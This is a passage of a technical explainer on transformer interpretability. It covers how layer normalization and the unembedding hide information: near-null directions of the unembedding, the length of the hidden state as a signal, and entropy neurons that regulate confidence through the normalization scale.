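# Information that layer normalization and the unembedding hide from a language model's output

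## What the final normalization and the unembedding remove

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that hold a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers for each input token and revise it layer by layer. To turn the finished vector into a prediction, the final normalization rescales it, and the unembedding then multiplies it by a matrix to give one score for every token in the vocabulary. Both steps lose information. Normalization removes the vector's overall length and, in some models, its mean, while the unembedding maps the vector to scores in a way that lets certain directions barely affect them. Researchers have found sizeable signals in the parts of the vector that these steps remove or weaken. Whether the model uses these signals matters to anyone trying to understand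 a network from the inside, because a common way to judge a component is by its visible effect on the scores.

### From hidden state to probabilities

The hidden state, or residual stream, at one token position is a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's width. OpenAI's GPT-2 Small has a width of 768, and Meta's LLaMA 2 7B has a width of 4,096.

Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head brings in information from other positions. It gives the current and earlier tokens weights that add up to one, then adds a mix of material from their hidden states in those proportions. An MLP works on one position only. Each of its neurons computes a single number from the hidden state, passes it through a nonlinear function and adds a fixed vector, the neuron's output weights, multiplied by the result. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric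 Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, write one layer of most such models as

$$a = \mathrm{Att}(\mathrm{Norm}_1(h)), \qquad m = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}_2(h + a)), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h + a + m.$$

Components change the hidden state h only by adding to it, so what one component adds stays there until another cancels it. Each component computes its output only from a normalized copy of h.

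Two normalizations are in wide use. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm, which GPT-2 and the open Pythia models use:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta_i, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j - \mu)^2}.$$

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that the division accounts for the benefits of LayerNorm and that the subtraction of the mean adds little. They dropped the subtraction:

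$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}.$$

In tests ranging from machine translation to image classification, RMSNorm gave quality comparable to layer normalization and cut running time by 7 to 64%. The Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm. In both formulas, γ and β are learned constants, the same for every input. The divisor, σ or RMS(x), is called the scale, and software adds a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.

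After the last layer the model normalizes the hidden state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token and d columns. The result is a list of logits, one per token, and the softmax turns logits into probabilities:

$$\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h), \qquad p_t = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_s e^{\ell_s}}.$$

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a head's excess attention when other tokens aren't relevant, because the attention weights must add up to one. Induction means copying a repeated sequence, such as predicting B after "A B … A". Ablation means replacing a component with zero, its average or its value on another input to see what depends on it. The logit lens applies the final normalization and W_U to the hidden state of an earlier layer, as if the network stopped there. The blogger nostalgebraist proposed it in *interpreting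 GPT* (2020), with the caveat that the activations presumably hold other information "that cannot be understood by looking at logits over tokens".

### Losses that the architecture fixes

The final normalization removes some information whatever the model's weights are. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean, which deletes the hidden state's component along the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1). Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023) give a short proof in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*. The numbers $x_i - \mu$ sum to zero, so the centred vector is at right angles to the all-ones vector. LayerNorm then divides by σ, which rescales the centred vector to length √d. RMSNorm sets the length without subtracting the mean.

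*Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes the output of LayerNorm, before the learned constants γ and β are applied, as a point on a sphere of d − 2 dimensions, and that of RMSNorm as a point on a sphere of d − 1. LayerNorm therefore removes two of the hidden state's d degrees of freedom, and RMSNorm removes one. The learned constants cannot restore them because, as Gupta and colleagues point out, μ and σ differ from one hidden state to the next, whereas γ and β are fixed.

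In a LayerNorm model, the hidden state's component along the mean direction (the all-ones vector) has no effect on the output, because every attention layer, every MLP and W_U has its own LayerNorm that first subtracts the mean. The mean doesn't affect the scale either, since σ measures spread around it. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) rely on this in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* when they remove the all-ones component from every weight that writes to the hidden state, which leaves the model's calculations unchanged.

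LayerNorm's mean subtraction usually removes little, because hidden states tend to have only a small component along the all-ones vector. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and measured the angle between the hidden states and this vector. In six models, the average angle was within 1.3 degrees of a right angle. In GPT-2 XL it was about 101 degrees, which corresponds to a component roughly a fifth as long as the hidden state. The six include two Llama models, whose hidden states have almost no component along the all-ones vector even though RMSNorm does not remove it. One would expect a similarly small component along any arbitrarily chosen direction in a space of thousands of dimensions.

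The softmax also removes any constant c added to every logit, because the addition multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by $e^c$, and the factor cancels. A component of the hidden state that raised all logits equally would therefore not change any probability, at least through that increase.

The final normalization removes the hidden state's absolute length. Doubling every number in the hidden state also doubles the RMS, so the normalized output stays the same and the absolute length never reaches W_U. However, all coordinates are divided by the same RMS, so a component that makes the state longer also makes every other coordinate smaller after normalization, and this does affect the output.

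### A worked example

An example is an RMSNorm model with a width of three, a vocabulary of two tokens and γ = 1. Its unembedding W_U uses the first normalized coordinate as the first token's logit and the second as the second token's logit, and it gives the third zero weight.

For the hidden state (2, 1, 0), the mean square is 5/3 and the scale is 1.29. Dividing the first two coordinates by the scale gives logits of 1.55 and 0.77, and the first token gets a probability of about 0.68. Changing the third coordinate to 4 raises the mean square to 7 and the scale to 2.65, so the logits fall to 0.76 and 0.38 and the probability drops to about 0.59. With a third coordinate of 40, the probability would be 0.51. As that coordinate grows, the probability approaches one half but cannot fall below it, because dividing both logits by the same positive number cannot change which is larger.

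So a coordinate that W_U multiplies by zero has made the model less confident without changing its ranking of the tokens. If we recompute the case of (2, 1, 4) with the scale held at its old value of 1.29, the probability returns to 0.68, so the whole effect came from the change in scale. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that lower confidence in much the same way, which they call entropy neurons.

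With LayerNorm, a large enough change of scale could in principle reorder the tokens where the constant β matters. Xu (2026) notes in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* that a change of scale multiplies the hidden state's contribution to the logits. β adds a separate contribution that does not change with the scale.

### Directions that training leaves faint

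In the example, W_U maps the third coordinate to zero, so that coordinate forms an exact null space. Some direction had to map to zero because W_U has fewer rows (two tokens) than columns (three dimensions). Real models have more tokens than dimensions. GPT-2 Small has 50,257 tokens and a width of 768, so a direction that maps to zero would have to be at right angles to all 50,257 token vectors. That puts 50,257 conditions on 768 unknowns, and no direction meets them unless the token vectors all lie in a smaller subspace. The null space of the unembedding described in the literature is therefore normally approximate.

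The tool for finding it is the singular value decomposition, which writes W_U as a sum

$$W_U = \sigma_1 a_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 a_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots + \sigma_d a_d v_d^{\top},$$

with the numbers σ running from the largest to the smallest and none of them negative. (These σ's have nothing to do with the standard deviation in LayerNorm.) The $v_i$ are d directions of the hidden state at right angles to one another. Each $a_i$ is a pattern over the vocabulary, also of unit length, and each singular value $\sigma_i$ is an amplification factor. One step along $v_i$ shifts the logits by the pattern $a_i$, with a total length of $\sigma_i$. A direction with a small singular value is one in which the hidden state can move a long way while the logits, taken over the whole vocabulary, hardly stir.

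Researchers commonly start by folding the learned weights γ into W_U and removing whatever cannot affect the output. Xu removes the equal shift of all logits and, in LayerNorm models, the mean direction, which leaves 2,047 directions to sort in Pythia-1B, whose width is 2,048.

Stolfo and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small, the unembedding matrix has 768 singular values, which drop sharply to nearly zero at about the 755th. The last dozen directions make up the model's effective null space. Nothing in the architecture requires this, so training must have produced it. They suspected dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Dropout encourages redundant encoding, which should make the token vectors closer to linearly dependent. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differ only in whether training applied dropout to the hidden state. The version with dropout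 had generally lower singular values, and the gap was widest for the ten or so smallest. One pair of small models is weak evidence for a general cause, but it shows that a training choice can bring the singular values in the effective null space closer to zero.

The dark subspace is the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values, whatever those values are. Cancedda (2024) defined it in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* and took the name from dark matter, which interacts with light only indirectly. It contains 256 of the 5,120 directions in LLaMA 2 13B. In GPT-2 Small it would contain about 38, three times as many as the dozen with near-zero singular values. Because the definition depends only on rank, the dark subspace can include directions whose singular values are not close to zero.

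In many models, the lowest-ranked directions still affect the logits substantially, unlike GPT-2's last dozen. Xu examined ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. Their singular values decline smoothly into the bottom 5%, without a sudden drop at its edge, and the mean square there is 0.31 to 0.41 of the average over all directions. A step in the dark subspace therefore typically moves the logits more than half as far as a step of the same size elsewhere. Only the two Qwen models had values close to zero in that band, two in the 8B model and three in the 1.7B, and these come from a few coordinates where the learned weight γ is itself almost zero. The dark subspace of Llama 3.1 is therefore not an effective null space, and arguments that treat it as one are suspect.

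The unembedding can shrink a component of the hidden state without erasing it. As long as no singular value of the unembedding matrix is exactly zero, the logits still determine the normalized hidden state, so an outsider with precise enough output probabilities can in principle recover it.

### Invisible to which reader?

A component of the network reads a direction if its output changes when the hidden state moves along that direction. A direction that is invisible to one component may therefore be read by another. After the last layer, only the final normalization and the unembedding W_U remain, so a signal that neither reads can no longer affect the prediction.

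Earlier in the network, many more components read the residual stream. Attention heads have matrices that compute which tokens to attend to and others that compute what to copy from them, and MLPs have input matrices. These matrices have their own weights, so they may respond to directions that W_U mostly ignores. An attention head at layer 6 can respond strongly to a vector in the dark subspace at layer 5, but the logit lens would show almost nothing of that vector because it uses W_U.

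Cancedda checked whether the weights of the LLaMA 2 models allow components to pass information through the dark subspace. He projected the matrices that read from and write to the hidden state onto the singular directions of W_U, and found that they vary widely in which directions they use. Some attention heads in the 70B model can write into the dark subspace, and the first MLP of the 13B model writes strongly into it. This shows only that the weights make such communication possible. Cancedda himself suggested that components with nothing useful to contribute might have learned to write their output where it does the least harm.

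The mean direction in a LayerNorm model is the other extreme, because no part of the model can read it. Most of the disputed cases lie between these two extremes.

### Four verdicts and how to tell them apart

A signal that W_U seems to ignore has four possible explanations. It may be unused, in which case removing or exchanging it changes the output no more than a matched control does. It may control the scale, like the third coordinate in the worked example. Attention heads or MLPs in later layers may use it. Or W_U may read it after all, in a way that affects the prediction. This can happen because a singular value sums over the whole vocabulary, whereas a prediction usually depends on a few plausible tokens. If those few differ along a direction in which the other tens of thousands are alike, the singular value will be small even though the direction has a large effect on the prediction.

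Showing that a hidden state contains information does not show that the model uses it. Researchers usually test for information with a probe, a classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the hidden state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, lists several problems with probes. A probe may pick up something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech. A powerful probe can score well on noise. Even a probe that avoids these problems may have found a property that no later layer uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes information that is present from information that later computation uses, and recommends changing the information to see whether later states change as expected.

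In practice, the information a probe can decode is not always the information that affects the model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the vectors at the objects' positions, but replacing those vectors did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer, although the probe recovered little about the count. For language models, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites amnesic probing, a 2021 method that deletes the property a probe has found and then measures the model's behaviour. In those experiments, a probe's performance was a poor guide to how much the task depended on the property. A probe has its own weights, so it can easily extract information from the hidden state that the network's later components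 do not use.

Reaching a verdict requires interventions, and the informative choices are where to intervene and whether to let the normalization scale change as a result. The table shows the results expected when only one verdict applies. "Yes" means that removing or exchanging the signal changes the output more than a matched control does.

| Verdict | At the final state, scale recomputed | At the final state, scale frozen | At an earlier layer |
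|---|---|---|---|
| Dead weight | no | no | no |
| Control of the scale | yes | no | yes, if the signal is already there |
| Channel for later computation | no | no | yes |
| Wrongly taken for invisible | yes | yes | yes, if the signal is already there |

The two middle columns follow a procedure that Stolfo and colleagues apply to single neurons. They set a neuron to its average activation and measure how much the loss (the penalty for giving the correct token a low probability) changes. This change is the total effect, TE. They then repeat the ablation with the scale held at its original value to measure the direct effect, DE. The share of the total effect that acts through the scale is 1 − DE/TE. In the worked example, the direct effect is zero, so the share is one.

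The effect of removing a signal at an earlier layer is harder to interpret. Removing it at layer 10 also removes whatever part would have survived to the final state, so the result means little unless the signal is also removed at the final state for comparison. Removing a long vector also changes the scale in every later normalization, which can disturb later layers even if none of them reads the vector. To show that the signal is a channel to later layers, one has to find the component that reads it, or at least keep those scales fixed.

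Deleting any 200 directions from a hidden state will do some damage, so amnesic probing compares each deletion with the deletion of an equal number of random directions. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) singles out this control as a guard against mistaking the effect of how much was removed for the effect of what was removed. Cancedda uses a random basis for the same purpose. However, the hidden state may have far more of its length in one set of directions than in another, so deleting equal numbers of directions can remove unequal amounts. Xu uses a stricter control, in which the random changes have the same length as the change under test.

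The result also depends on the kind of ablation. Replacing a signal with its average, or with its value from another text, preserves whatever is the same in every text. A constant vector would therefore appear unused in such a test even if the whole network relied on it, and only setting it to zero would reveal that reliance. However, setting a signal to zero can produce a hidden state that never occurs in normal operation, and the damage may then be due more to the unusual state than to the loss of the signal.

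## The length of the hidden state as a carrier of information

The length of a hidden state h, written ‖h‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. In an RMSNorm model, the scale is this length divided by √d. The same holds in a LayerNorm model after the mean is subtracted from every coordinate. Every attention layer, every MLP and W_U receives a normalized copy of the hidden state, so two hidden states that differ only in length produce the same output from each.

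The network still retains the hidden state's length, because each component adds its output to the hidden state itself, not to the normalized copy. Suppose we double the hidden state h halfway through the network. The next component gets the same normalized copy as before, so it adds the same vector u. The sum, 2h + u, points in the same direction as h + u/2. The same happens at each later addition, so doubling the hidden state changes the prediction exactly as halving every later output at that position would.

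### Growth over layers and spread between inputs

In many language models, the hidden state gets longer from layer to layer. In 2023 measurements on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, it grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or about fivefold in total. These measurements exclude the first token, whose length changes differently. Much of the growth seems to come from the weights. Later MLPs produce longer outputs than earlier ones even for random inputs of equal length, and between layers 30 and 43 the outputs for random inputs grow at about the same rate as those for real text. In some Pythia models, however, the hidden state gets shorter again in the last two layers.

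Figliolia and Millidge (2026) explain in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that adding updates to the hidden state tends to lengthen it. When an update is at right angles to the hidden state, their squared lengths add, so the hidden state gets longer. Only an update that points partly against the hidden state can shorten it. If a hidden state starts at length 1 and receives n updates, each of length 1 and at right angles to the current state, its final length is √(1 + n). For the hidden state to grow by a constant percentage with each update, the updates must get longer along with it.

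One conjecture is that the updates are longer because old information is hard to erase. To remove a vector, a component would have to write its exact negative, but the normalized copy does not show the vector's length. Writing new information as a longer vector makes the old information relatively smaller, whatever its original length.

Length also varies between inputs at the same layer, though perhaps not by much. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, ran 40 short-answer prompts through seven models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Averaged over layers, the standard deviation of the length was 2.3 to 3.6% of its mean. For vectors of width $d$ with independent random coordinates, this ratio would be about $1/\sqrt{2d}$, or 1.1% at a width of 4,096.

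However, these prompts were very similar. Guda reworded a set of simple questions, and the sample prompts for them end in "Final answer:". The hidden states also appear to come only from each prompt's last token, as in Guda's other geometric measurements. We can therefore infer little from the figure about how much the length differs between, say, a comma and a rare noun in the same text. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (Vardhan and Teja, 2026) gives a much wider range for the middle layers of Pythia-410M, typically 15 to 25, but this covers several layers at once.

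### Two ways in which length reaches later layers

A long hidden state is harder to turn than a short one. If an update of length a is at right angles to a hidden state of length r, the hidden state turns by an angle θ, where

$$\tan\theta = \frac{a}{r}.$$

An update of length 10 turns a hidden state of length 100 by 5.7 degrees, but one of length 1,000 by only 0.6 degrees. Later components respond to the hidden state's direction, so the same update has far less influence in the second case. Figliolia and Millidge add that a component cannot correct for this, because its input is normalized. Training can fit the component's output to the typical length at its layer, but the update will then be too weak for tokens with unusually long hidden states and too strong for those with short ones. The 3% spread in Guda's prompts would have little effect, since a hidden state that is 3% longer turns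 about 3% less. With the fivefold growth in GPT-2 XL, however, an early update that kept its original size would turn the hidden state only about a fifth as far at layer 41.

Later layers can also recover the length if some part of the hidden state is the same for every token. Suppose one coordinate always holds the value c. RMSNorm divides it by the scale, so with c = 6, a scale of 2 gives 3 and a scale of 4 gives 1.5 (before the learned weight γ). A neuron that reads this coordinate therefore receives a smaller number when the hidden state is longer. LayerNorm would turn the coordinate into (c − μ)/σ, which also depends on the mean. If two coordinates always hold c and −c, their difference after normalization is 2c/σ, which doesn't depend on the mean. A constant component along any other direction perpendicular to the all-ones vector would also work.

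If two hidden states have different lengths but the same fixed, nonzero value in one coordinate, they point in different directions, so their normalized copies differ. This limits the claim by Figliolia and Millidge that a layer cannot detect the length of a token's hidden state. The claim holds for hidden states that differ in length but have the same direction.

Trained models may or may not use such a reference. Guda notes, citing earlier work, that a few coordinates have very large values that stay roughly constant across inputs, which makes them candidates. But a coordinate that accounts for nearly all of the length would be a poor gauge of it, because its normalized value would stay close to √d whatever the other coordinates did.

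In a LayerNorm model, the mean direction cannot affect the output directly or through the scale, because every LayerNorm deletes it and the scale does not depend on it. Researchers can therefore remove it from the weights without changing the output. Stolfo and colleagues did this, and TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, does it by default. In an RMSNorm model, the same edit would generally change the scale and therefore the output.

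### Normalization as a nonlinear function

Of the steps in LayerNorm, only the division by the scale is nonlinear, as Riechers (2024) points out in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*. Winsor (2022), in *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, explored what a network can compute with this division alone. The basic operation takes a vector and sets its length to (almost) one:

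$$u(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\|x\|^2 + \epsilon}}.$$

The first construction stretches the input before normalizing it. For example, it can multiply the first coordinate of points on a circle of radius 1 by 5. The point (0.5, 0.87) becomes (2.5, 0.87), and normalization then brings its first coordinate to 0.94. The mirror image (−0.5, 0.87) ends up with a first coordinate of −0.94. For most points the first coordinate ends up near 1 or −1, so the operation approximates the sign function. Winsor gives the example of a network that reduces a temperature scale to "hot" and "cold".

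The second construction adds a constant instead. If we add 2 to the first coordinate and then normalize, both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) end with a first coordinate of 1, while (0, 1) ends with 0.89. This approximates an absolute value, which could separate extreme temperatures from ordinary ones. The fixed coordinate described earlier works in much the same way. Normalizing (x, c) to length one turns c into $c/\sqrt{x^2 + c^2}$, which for positive c is largest at x = 0 and falls equally on both sides.

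Winsor then trained small networks in which normalization was the only nonlinear step. One of width three learned to separate two classes of points that form a spiral. A deeper one came close to separating the regions of a sphere cut into eight parts, with neighbouring parts in opposite classes. A purely linear network could do neither. These results show that changes of length before normalization can support nonlinear computation. They are not evidence that language models learned to use length this way, because a transformer also has other nonlinear steps, in its MLPs and in the softmax of its attention heads.

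### Changing the length inside trained models

Vardhan and Teja tested the role of length by changing the hidden states of all tokens at layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M. They either multiplied each hidden state by a factor or rotated it towards a random direction, and matched the two changes so that both moved it the same distance. They measured the model's loss on 281 Wikipedia sentences and its accuracy on 200 sentence pairs that test subject-verb agreement, such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs".

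| Change to the hidden state | Rise in loss, distance 1 | Rise in loss, distance 5 | Agreement accuracy, distance 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 89.5% |
| Length only | 0.009 | 0.70 | 69.1% |
| Direction only | 0.368 | 3.76 | 87.9% |

The much smaller rise in loss from rescaling fits the rotation argument. Changing only the length leaves the next component's input unchanged and affects the prediction only through later additions, whereas a rotation changes that input immediately. The two changes were also equal in size only at the point where Vardhan and Teja applied them. By the final layer, with an initial distance of 5, the rotated hidden states had moved about three times as far from their original values as the rescaled ones.

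The result for verb agreement is the opposite and is harder to explain. Rotation raised the loss from 4.1 to nearly 7.9, so the model had become very bad at predicting text, yet it still chose the right verb form almost as often as before. Changing the length raised the loss far less but lowered agreement accuracy by 20 percentage points. This is causal evidence that length affects the model's behaviour, but it covers only one grammatical phenomenon in one model, with five random seeds.

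Vardhan and Teja suggest that the length of a word's hidden state encodes how deep the word sits in the sentence's parse tree, the diagram of which words depend on which. Their evidence is only correlational. The correlation between length and parse depth is 0.142, so depth accounts for about 2% of the variation in length. The correlation drops to 0.036 when they disturb the length, but disturbing the length at random would weaken its correlation with anything. A probe given only the length could identify a word's part of speech 29.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance and 81.6% for a probe given only the direction. This result doesn't show that the model uses the part-of-speech information in the length either.

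Vardhan and Teja traced the damage by restoring the original LayerNorm outputs in the altered layers while leaving the hidden state changed. This recovered 29.9% of the loss caused by changes of length and 13.7% of the loss caused by rotation. LayerNorm removes a pure change of length, so its outputs can differ only after a component has added something to the rescaled hidden state. The recovery therefore doesn't show that LayerNorm passes the length on as a separate signal.

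The results also vary with the model. In Pythia-1.4B and OPT-1.3B, which both use LayerNorm, rotation again did far more damage to the loss than a change of length. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, small changes of length by contrast did about five times as much damage as rotations. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalization explains the difference. But RMSNorm discards the overall length just as LayerNorm does, and results from one RMSNorm model aren't enough to tell whether the normalization or something else about the model is responsible.

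Guda compared length and direction in ten instruction-tuned models by changing a large component of the hidden state at one early layer. This component covers more than 99% of the dimensions, leaving out the direction of the predicted token's row in W_U and the few directions in which the prompts differ most. Halving the component shifted the output distribution by an average of 0.047 nats (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ). Shuffling its coordinates and flipping some of their signs, which keeps its length but scrambles its direction, shifted the distribution by 2.85 nats.

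The sixtyfold gap overstates the difference, because scrambling moves the component almost three times as far as halving does. Halving also changed what the models wrote. In a separate test with more varied prompts, Guda let the models write 64 tokens after the same kind of change, and only 39% of the continuations matched the originals, compared with 6% after scrambling.

Both studies found that a model's behaviour depends on the length of its hidden state, but in most of the models tested it depends much more on the direction. Neither intervention shows whether the length encodes a token's frequency, its position or the model's uncertainty. Rescaling the hidden state changes the relative weight of every later update, so it would do damage even if the length encoded nothing.

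### Models whose layers cannot use the length

Another approach is to train models whose hidden state has a fixed length. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, trained small transformers that rescale the hidden state to length one before each component and again after the component's output is added. On addition and multiplication modulo 113, ordinary transformers first memorize their training examples and only much later learn the general rule, a delay known as grokking. With a fixed length, the delay disappeared. On a different task, combining permutations of five elements, the fixed-length models reached perfect accuracy on the training examples but did not generalize within the training time. These models' logits were also capped, so the fixed length may not be the only cause of the failure.

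Figliolia and Millidge, at the AI company Zyphra, tried a less restrictive change in language models. Their norm-agnostic residual network stores the hidden state's direction as a vector of length √d and its length as a separate number. Layers read and change only the direction. Multiplying each layer's output by the current length made training unstable, because outputs tend to point along the hidden state early in training and the growth compounds from layer to layer. So they first subtract the mean from the output and remove the part parallel to the hidden state. They then rescale the result to length √d and multiply it by two learned factors. The first, α, sets the largest update a layer can make. The second, m, lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the direction of the hidden state. Each update then turns the hidden state by an angle whose tangent is αm, regardless of the hidden state's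 length.

They trained five pairs of models, with and without this change, on 50 billion tokens each. The models had 18 to 40 layers and about 900 million parameters, with some 150 million active for each token. The training loss was lower with the change in all five pairs, by much more in the deepest models than in the shallowest. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, accuracy rose by 0.9 percentage points at 18 layers and by 1.9 points at 40. Results on the other six tests were mixed.

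If layers in an ordinary model relied heavily on the length, removing it should have made predictions worse. These results suggest that layers can do without it, and that the way a growing hidden state weakens later updates is mostly harmful. But the new models also gained the factor m, which lets each layer adjust its own influence to the input and could replace whatever the length had contributed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the length.

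The length also kept one function in these models, setting the confidence of the prediction. The network compares the final direction with each token's vector and multiplies the similarities by the accumulated length, so a longer hidden state gives a sharper distribution. In an ordinary model, the overall length can't do this because the final normalization divides it out.

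## Neurons that lower confidence by writing where the unembedding barely reads

A component can lower the model's confidence by lengthening the hidden state in a direction that W_U barely reads, as the third coordinate did in the worked example. Some neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 and several other models work largely in this way. Researchers call them entropy neurons, after the entropy of the output distribution,

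$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t,$$

which is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely.

### Large weights with little visible effect

While building a tool that draws the flow of information through GPT-2, Katz and Belinkov (*VISIT*, 2023) noticed that some neurons were almost always active. On 100 factual prompts, such as "The capital of Norway is", each of the last six layers of GPT-2 Medium had at least one neuron that was among the 100 most active of the layer's 4,096 more than 85% of the time. These neurons had exceptionally large output weights, but applying the logit lens to those weights gave unusually even probabilities across the vocabulary, so the neurons seemed to favour no token strongly. Katz and Belinkov proposed that the neurons add something like a constant bias to the hidden state, but did not intervene on them to test this.

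Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found such a neuron in a different way. They studied copies of GPT-2 trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. A weight therefore stays large only if the rest of the training keeps pushing it back up, so a neuron with large weights should be doing something that lowers the loss. In one copy of GPT-2 Medium, the neuron with the 15th largest weights had the least varied effect on the logits of any neuron. It was in the last layer, so if its large weights were useful, they had to work through the final normalization.

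Weight decay is a reason to investigate such a neuron, but it doesn't show what the neuron does. Most of the other neurons with very large weights responded mainly to the token that marks the beginning of a text, which has no obvious connection with confidence.

Gurnee and colleagues then fixed the neuron's activation at increasing values and compared the results with those for 20 ordinary neurons from the last two layers. The scale rose steeply and the entropy rose with it, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. In the layer before, they found a neuron whose output weights point almost the opposite way (cosine similarity −0.886). Raising its activation lowered both the scale and the entropy. They warned that forcing a neuron to chosen values doesn't show that the model uses it this way on ordinary text. They also saw cases where a higher activation of the entropy neuron made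 the model more confident.

### Why extra length acts like a higher temperature

Wendler (2024), in *Confidence regulation using null-space of output embeddings*, gives a short derivation of the mechanism. Split the final hidden state z into a part $z_U$ that W_U reads and a part $z_\perp$ in its exact null space, then add a vector t that also lies in the null space. If normalization simply divides by the length, the logits become

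$$W_U\,\frac{z+t}{\|z+t\|} = \frac{W_U z_U}{\|z+t\|},$$

because W_U maps both $z_\perp$ and t to zero. The added vector appears only in the denominator, so the new logits are the old ones divided by $\|z+t\|/\|z\|$. People who use language models do the same thing when they raise the temperature, a number by which the software divides all logits before the softmax.

The temperature rises only if t makes the hidden state longer, which depends on what the state already contains. Suppose W_U ignores one direction, the rest of the state has length 10, and a neuron adds 3 along that direction. If the state had no component there, its length grows 4%, from 10 to 10.4. If it had a component of 8, its length grows 16%, from 12.8 to 14.9. If the component was −8, the length falls from 12.8 to 11.2 and the model becomes more confident.

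This arithmetic accounts for the neuron Gurnee and colleagues found with the opposite effect, and may explain their puzzling cases. It also gives a reason for the large weights. If the state has no component in a neuron's direction, the neuron must add a vector comparable in length to the state itself to lengthen it substantially, since adding a tenth of the length at a right angle increases the scale by only 0.5%. A constant component along that direction, like the bias Katz and Belinkov proposed, would make each later addition more effective.

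### Measuring the effect through the scale

Stolfo and colleagues set out to measure how these neurons act on ordinary text. They began by looking for neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small with large output weights w and a low logit variance,

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w) = \mathrm{Var}_t\!\left(\frac{u_t \cdot w}{\|u_t\|\,\|w\|}\right),$$

where $u_t$ is the row of W_U for token t and the variance runs over the whole vocabulary. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the neuron's output and the token's vector. A neuron that pushes all logits by about the same amount has a low variance, and so does one that barely moves any of them. In both cases its direct effect on the probabilities should be small. Six of the layer's 3,072 neurons stood out.

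They ran 25,600 tokens of web text through the model and, for the six entropy neurons and 100 randomly chosen neurons, measured the total effect of ablating each neuron and the direct effect with the scale frozen. The two effects hardly differed for the random neurons, but for the entropy neurons the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, in some cases only a small fraction of it, as one would expect if these neurons mainly control the scale.

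Two features of this test limit what it can establish. The total effect is an average of absolute changes,

$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\mathcal{L}_{\text{original}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ablated}}\bigr|,$$

so a neuron that raises the loss by 0.1 on half the tokens and lowers it by 0.1 on the other half scores 0.1, even though removing it would leave the average loss unchanged. A large total effect therefore shows that the neuron influences predictions, but not that it improves them. Ablation to the average also leaves any constant contribution in place, so the neurons may well supply a constant bias too.

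The next step was to find out where the neurons write. For each neuron, Stolfo and colleagues computed

$$\rho = \frac{\|V_0^{\top} w\|}{\|w\|},$$

the length of the part of w that lies in the effective null space, as a fraction of its whole length. The columns of V₀ are the k directions with the smallest singular values in W_U. In GPT-2 Small they used k = 12, to match the dozen near-zero singular values. A random vector would have a ρ of about $\sqrt{12/768}$, or 0.125. The entropy neurons wrote almost exclusively into these directions. Across the whole layer, the neurons with the highest ρ also had the largest share of their effect, 1 − DE/TE, passing through the scale.

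The results were similar in LLaMA 2 7B. A distinct group of last-layer neurons wrote mostly into the unembedding's 40 weakest directions (k = 40, about 1% of 4,096) and acted through the normalization scale. On 4,000 tokens, ablating such neurons changed the entropy but rarely changed which token ranked first.

The same analysis of GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B also turned up neurons that write mainly into the weakest 1% of directions. About 80% of the neurons' effect passed through the normalization scale in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% did in the Pythia and Gemma models. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and training explain the gap. Xu found that Pythia's singular values don't drop sharply to near zero, so a neuron that writes into its weakest directions probably still moves the logits directly, which may explain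 Pythia's lower share.

The mechanism requires the final normalization. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that replacing LayerNorm with a linear operation disables the entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium.

### How much of the null space comes from preparing the weights

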